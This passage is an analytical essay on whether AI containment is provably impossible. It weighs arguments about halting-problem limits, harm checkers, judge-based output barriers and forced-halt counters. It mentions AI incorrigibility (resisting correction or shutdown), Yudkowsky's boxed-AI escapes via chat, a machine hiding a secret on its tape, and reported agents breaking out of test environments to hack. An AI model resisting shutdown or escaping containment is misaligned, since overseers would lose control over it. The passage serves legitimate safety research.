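Tamlyn Hunt, a scholar at the University of California, Santa Barbara, went further in a Scientific American opinion piece, *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, written after the upheaval at OpenAI in November 2023. Hunt relies on Yampolskiy's 2022 paper and doesn't mention Alfonseca and colleagues. "We now know there is no solution" to the control problem, he writes. He argues that any safeguards will be only probabilistic and that a superintelligence will exploit the smallest hole in them, so he wants a global pause in the development of the most advanced models while people debate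 safety. He thinks work on safer AI does harm because it lets developers carry on in the belief that somebody will find the solutions in time.

Neither of the two experts Hunt spoke to went that far. Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of AI safety, told him that nothing in the real world is perfect, only "good enough" or "not good enough". Yampolskiy guessed that safety research might raise the chance of an aligned and controllable AI from 1% to perhaps 2%. When Hunt suggested that one in a trillion might become two in a trillion, Yampolskiy answered, "So you're telling me there's a chance." None of these figures comes from a theorem. A pause may be a good idea, but the case for it depends on how likely a disaster is and how much a pause would help, and impossibility proofs cannot settle either question.

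Haider reached a different practical conclusion in *The Impossibility of AI Containment* (2024), which does use the paper by Alfonseca and colleagues. Haider defines complete control as the ability to predict everything an AI does and to ensure that it meets safety requirements in every possible scenario, and gives five reasons why nobody can have it:

- Incompleteness: some orders contradict themselves, as with Yampolskiy's "Disobey!"
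- Indeterminacy: nobody can write down moral rules that cover every case.
- Incorrigibility: an AI may resist correction or shutdown if that would get in the way of its goal.
- Unverifiability: by Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system cannot in general prove its own soundness, so an AI that designs a more powerful successor may be unable to prove the successor safe.
- Incomputability: no algorithm can solve the harming problem.

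On the last point, Haider repeats the weak step in Corollary 3, that if a machine can simulate any program, nobody can decide whether it is harmful. Sandbox shows that this doesn't follow. But Haider's recommendation needs only a much weaker claim. Haider wants computing power, time and funding to go into detecting and correcting unexpected behaviour, through monitoring, human oversight and, where possible, formal verification. Haider also discusses the small but nonzero error rate that the news stories had left out. It's hard to tell how much the recommendation would change in practice, because Haider gives no figures for current spending on the pursuit of perfect containment.

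## Objections and replies: what the theorem says about real AI systems

### Checking every program or only one

CSER published its response in February 2021 because many news stories implied that nobody could design a complex AI without unintended consequences. If that were true, it would make sense to move money out of formal verification and AI safety research. The centre replied that the theorem is about arbitrary programs, whereas engineers work on particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

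Alfonseca and colleagues tried to close this gap by assuming that a useful superintelligence must be able to run any program. CSER replied that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines, and that it wouldn't need to, because the problems people want to solve aren't arbitrary. People can also carry out any program with pencil and paper, but hardly anyone would call them unpredictable in principle, because they have reasons for what they do.

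Not running arbitrary subroutines would be a large sacrifice, because AI agents already write and run new programs routinely, and much of their value comes from this. Programs that are unpredictable in principle are also more common than CSER suggests when it says that writing one takes deliberate effort. A web browser runs whatever script a page contains, and no algorithm can decide for every possible script whether it will finish. Browsers are still reasonably safe because they keep scripts away from the rest of the computer, much as Sandbox does with the programs it simulates.

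How many particular programs people can check is a practical question, and the answer changed a great deal in 2026. Formal verification used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the verification company Theorem. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs run to 180 million lines. Nobody has to read them, because a small, separately verified program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof the AI writes, as Kleppmann (2025) had explained in *Prediction*.

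EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs about 239 places where a test program feeds data into one of the libraries. For each, Claude proved that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash or memory error, on any input under 64 MB. The proofs assume a simplified model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. There are more than 2^500,000,000 possible inputs of that size, too many to test one by one.

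These results weaken the claim by Alfonseca and colleagues that formal verification is only available for highly restricted programs and inputs. The libraries are real software, and most of their programmers presumably never expected anyone to prove anything about the code. But checking an AI for harm is different, because nobody has defined harm to humans as exactly as engineers can define a crash. A neural network's behaviour also depends on billions of numbers set during training. The code that multiplies and adds those numbers could pass every test for crashes even if the network gave disastrous advice.

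CSER accepted that complex programs can have consequences that nobody foresees in practice, and called this a great potential source of risk. Its objection defeats the claim that nobody can ever show a superintelligence to be safe, but a safety proof for a particular superintelligence may still be far too hard to find.

### Predicting harm or preventing it

The theorem's function, Harm, must never pass a harmful program and never refuse a harmless one. Without the second requirement, a checker is easy to write, because it can simply refuse every program. A more useful checker might spend an hour searching for a proof that a program is harmless, and let the program run only if it finds one.

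The theorem does imply that any conservative check that always gives an answer must reject infinitely many harmless cases. If it rejected only finitely many, adding those to it as a list of exceptions would make it right every time, which Theorem 1 rules out. But a check can reject infinitely many harmless programs and still pass all the ones that people need.

Another option is to let the program run and block the harmful action when the program attempts it. Suppose a computer in a chemical plant can hurt people only by opening a certain valve, and a mechanical lock holds the valve shut whenever anyone is in the building. Nobody has to predict whether the computer will ever try to open the valve. In the setting of the proof, where HarmHumans() is the only harmful command, a barrier like this would stop every harmful program in time and never interfere with a harmless one.

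In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) describe a barrier for AI systems. A second program, the judge, examines each input together with the AI's output. If the judge disapproves, the system returns a dummy answer that the judge accepts. For example, if a program that estimates the probability that a photo shows a cat outputs 1.3, a final step can change this to 1. As long as the AI and the judge always finish, the combined system never produces an output that the judge would reject, however bad the AI is. The barrier requires more computing time and produces some useless answers. Developers already put similar filters on chatbots, but those filters are trained models, so they lack this guarantee.

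A barrier only works if it can recognise a harmful action, and real harm seldom comes from a single command that is clearly harmful. An order for laboratory supplies may be innocent or part of a disaster, depending on what happens next, so a barrier that has to tell the difference must again predict consequences. Even plain text can be dangerous. Fox (2024) notes in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that Yudkowsky, playing a boxed AI, escaped in three of five experiments using only a chat interface. This difficulty is serious, but it doesn't come from the halting problem, since the proof assumes that we already know exactly what counts as harm.

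Caution also makes an AI less useful, and Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, describes several ways this can happen. If a monitor uses a simple logical language, the AI cannot make any decision that the language cannot express. If the AI must attach a proof of safety to every action, the monitor can check the proof quickly, but the AI cannot take safe actions whose proofs are too complex. If the AI may only plan a few steps ahead, it will miss long-term consequences. These examples do not show how large the loss of usefulness would be. A medical AI that may only recommend drugs from an approved list is also less useful, and many hospitals would accept that.

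### Machines with limited time and memory

The proof relies on programs that may run forever, on machines with unlimited memory. If we ask only whether a program will do harm within its first t steps on a given input, a checker can simulate those steps and report whether harm occurs. This gives the right answer for every program, including HaltHarm.

Limited memory has a similar effect even without a time limit. A computer with M bits of memory has 2^M possible states. If it runs for more than 2^M steps without new input, it must repeat a state. Each state determines the next, so the computer will then loop forever. A checker can therefore simulate the computer for 2^M steps and conclude that a program still running after that will never stop.

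This method is hopeless in practice. A memory of 300 bits, enough to store 37 letters, has about 2 × 10^90 possible states, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues add that checking any computer would take a much larger one, and checking that one would take one larger still. But time is a bigger obstacle than memory, since a simulation with a step counter needs only about twice as much memory as the original. Even if the check covers only a year of an AI's work, the simulation takes about a year on the same hardware, and it would need all of the AI's inputs for that year in advance.

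Melo and colleagues therefore want engineers to design AI systems that always halt and are simple enough to analyze. A standard neural network already halts because it performs a fixed number of operations on each input, but running it in a loop can remove that guarantee. A chatbot produces its answer piece by piece until it outputs an end marker, which might never come, so developers cut it off after a set number of steps. An agent that calls the chatbot repeatedly may still never stop, even though each call ends.

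The simplest remedy is a counter that forces the whole system into a final state when the count runs out. Melo and colleagues suggest a limit on the order of 2^80, rather than 2^1,000,000. A supercomputer that performs 10^18 operations a second would complete 2^80 operations in two weeks. They also suggest having only about 2^5 final states, so that human specialists can examine each one.

They also propose giving the AI a goal that makes it ever more costly to continue:

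U(t, s) = R(s) − αe^(βt)

Here R(s) is the reward for reaching state s, t is the running time, and α and β are positive constants. If the rewards have an upper limit, the penalty eventually outweighs all of them, and an AI that maximised U would stop. The penalty is a weaker safeguard than a counter, which stops the system whatever its goal. It works only if the AI pursues U, and Melo and colleagues themselves warn that a trained model may pursue a different goal from the one its designers specified.

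Halting is not always enough to make safety decidable, despite the title of Melo and colleagues' paper. It is enough for the question in Theorem 1, which concerns one program on one input, because the checker can run the simulation to the end. But Englert and colleagues described railway-switch software that always finishes quickly, and no algorithm can vet all such software because the signals can be any length. For a guarantee that covers every input, designers also have to limit the size of the inputs, as Melo and colleagues do in their neural-network example. With L bits of input, there are 2^L cases to check. Melo and colleagues also stress that a decidable system need not be safe, and a program that always halts may indeed do harm every time it runs.

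Gumbau Mezquita accepts that safety is decidable for a single fixed, finite system, but replies that the check may take impossibly long. Chess, for example, is finite, but no computer can go through all of its roughly 10^44 positions. Gumbau Mezquita's larger claim is that no algorithm can certify safety across all finite systems. This rests on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can decide, for every statement in a standard logical language, whether it holds in all finite structures. Gumbau Mezquita argues that an AI that rewrites its own code needs this broader guarantee because it may turn itself into any finite system.

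But an AI that rewrites itself on a computer with M bits of memory only moves among the same 2^M states, so a complete check of that computer would cover all its later versions. The broader guarantee is necessary only if the AI can keep acquiring hardware without limit. Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. This doesn't follow either, because an AI might be free to change everything about itself except a barrier that blocks its harmful actions. Gumbau Mezquita nearly concedes this by saying that the paper's theorem on self-modification need not apply to an AI permitted only a small, fixed set of changes.

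### Recognising a superintelligence

Alfonseca and colleagues also inferred from Rice's theorem that we may not know when a superintelligence has arrived. Fox argues that the theorem doesn't support this, because intelligence depends on how a machine computes as well as what it computes.

He calls any set of Turing machines a trait. A trait is semantic if, whenever one machine has it, so does every machine that computes the same function. Otherwise it is syntactic. For instance, two machines may both compute the Fibonacci numbers, one in seconds and the other in centuries. They share every semantic trait but differ in speed, which is syntactic. Rice's theorem applies only to semantic traits.

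Fox calls a trait time-bounded if there is a computable function t such that every machine with the trait halts on every input of length n within t(n) steps. A time-bounded trait that some machine has can't be semantic, because adding enough useless loops to that machine makes it exceed the time limit without changing its answers. Fox conjectures that intelligence is time-bounded. He suggests that people would have thought ChatGPT less intelligent if it had taken a year to answer each question. He is more confident that superintelligence is time-bounded, since by definition it beats humans at everything, including very fast games such as bullet chess. If he is right, Rice's theorem doesn't apply, and he thinks an algorithm for recognising superintelligence may exist.

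The criticism of Alfonseca et al. is fair, but the hope is probably too optimistic. Suppose G is a superintelligent program. For any program T and input I, we can write a new program that, given a question of length n, first simulates T on I for n steps. If T has not stopped by then, the new program passes the question to G. Otherwise it prints nonsense. With an efficient simulator, this adds little to the running time.

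Let G be a superintelligent program and T any program. We can build a new program that first simulates T for as many steps as the question is long, then answers as G would if T has not stopped, and wrongly if it has. The new program answers every question as well as G does if T never stops, but fails on every question above a certain length if T stops. An algorithm that could recognise superintelligence would therefore solve the halting problem, provided superintelligence means answering questions of every length well and within a time limit that leaves room for the simulation. This argument does not need Rice's theorem. It fails if the definition covers only questions up to a fixed length, because a checker could then, in principle, try them all.

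Fox treats containment in a similar way. In his definition, a contained machine must not leak dangerous information in its output or while it is working. He imagines a machine that writes a secret on its tape, erases it, and then computes what a safe machine would. The two machines' outputs are identical, but anybody watching the tape could have read the secret. Containment in this sense is syntactic, so Rice's theorem leaves open whether it is decidable.

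However, Fox reads Alfonseca and colleagues as using containment to mean only that a machine's outputs do not harm humans, and he grants that containment in this sense is semantic and therefore undecidable. His argument also does not refute Theorem 1, because they proved it directly from the halting problem. He suspects that containment is undecidable even in his own sense, and cites Yudkowsky's experiments as a reason. But those experiments show how easily a human gatekeeper can give in, which has no bearing on whether an algorithm could decide containment.

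Experts could also test an AI in isolation for signs of superintelligence, but test environments do not always contain the AI. According to Newpost.gr's *Bloomberg* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments and carried out hacking.
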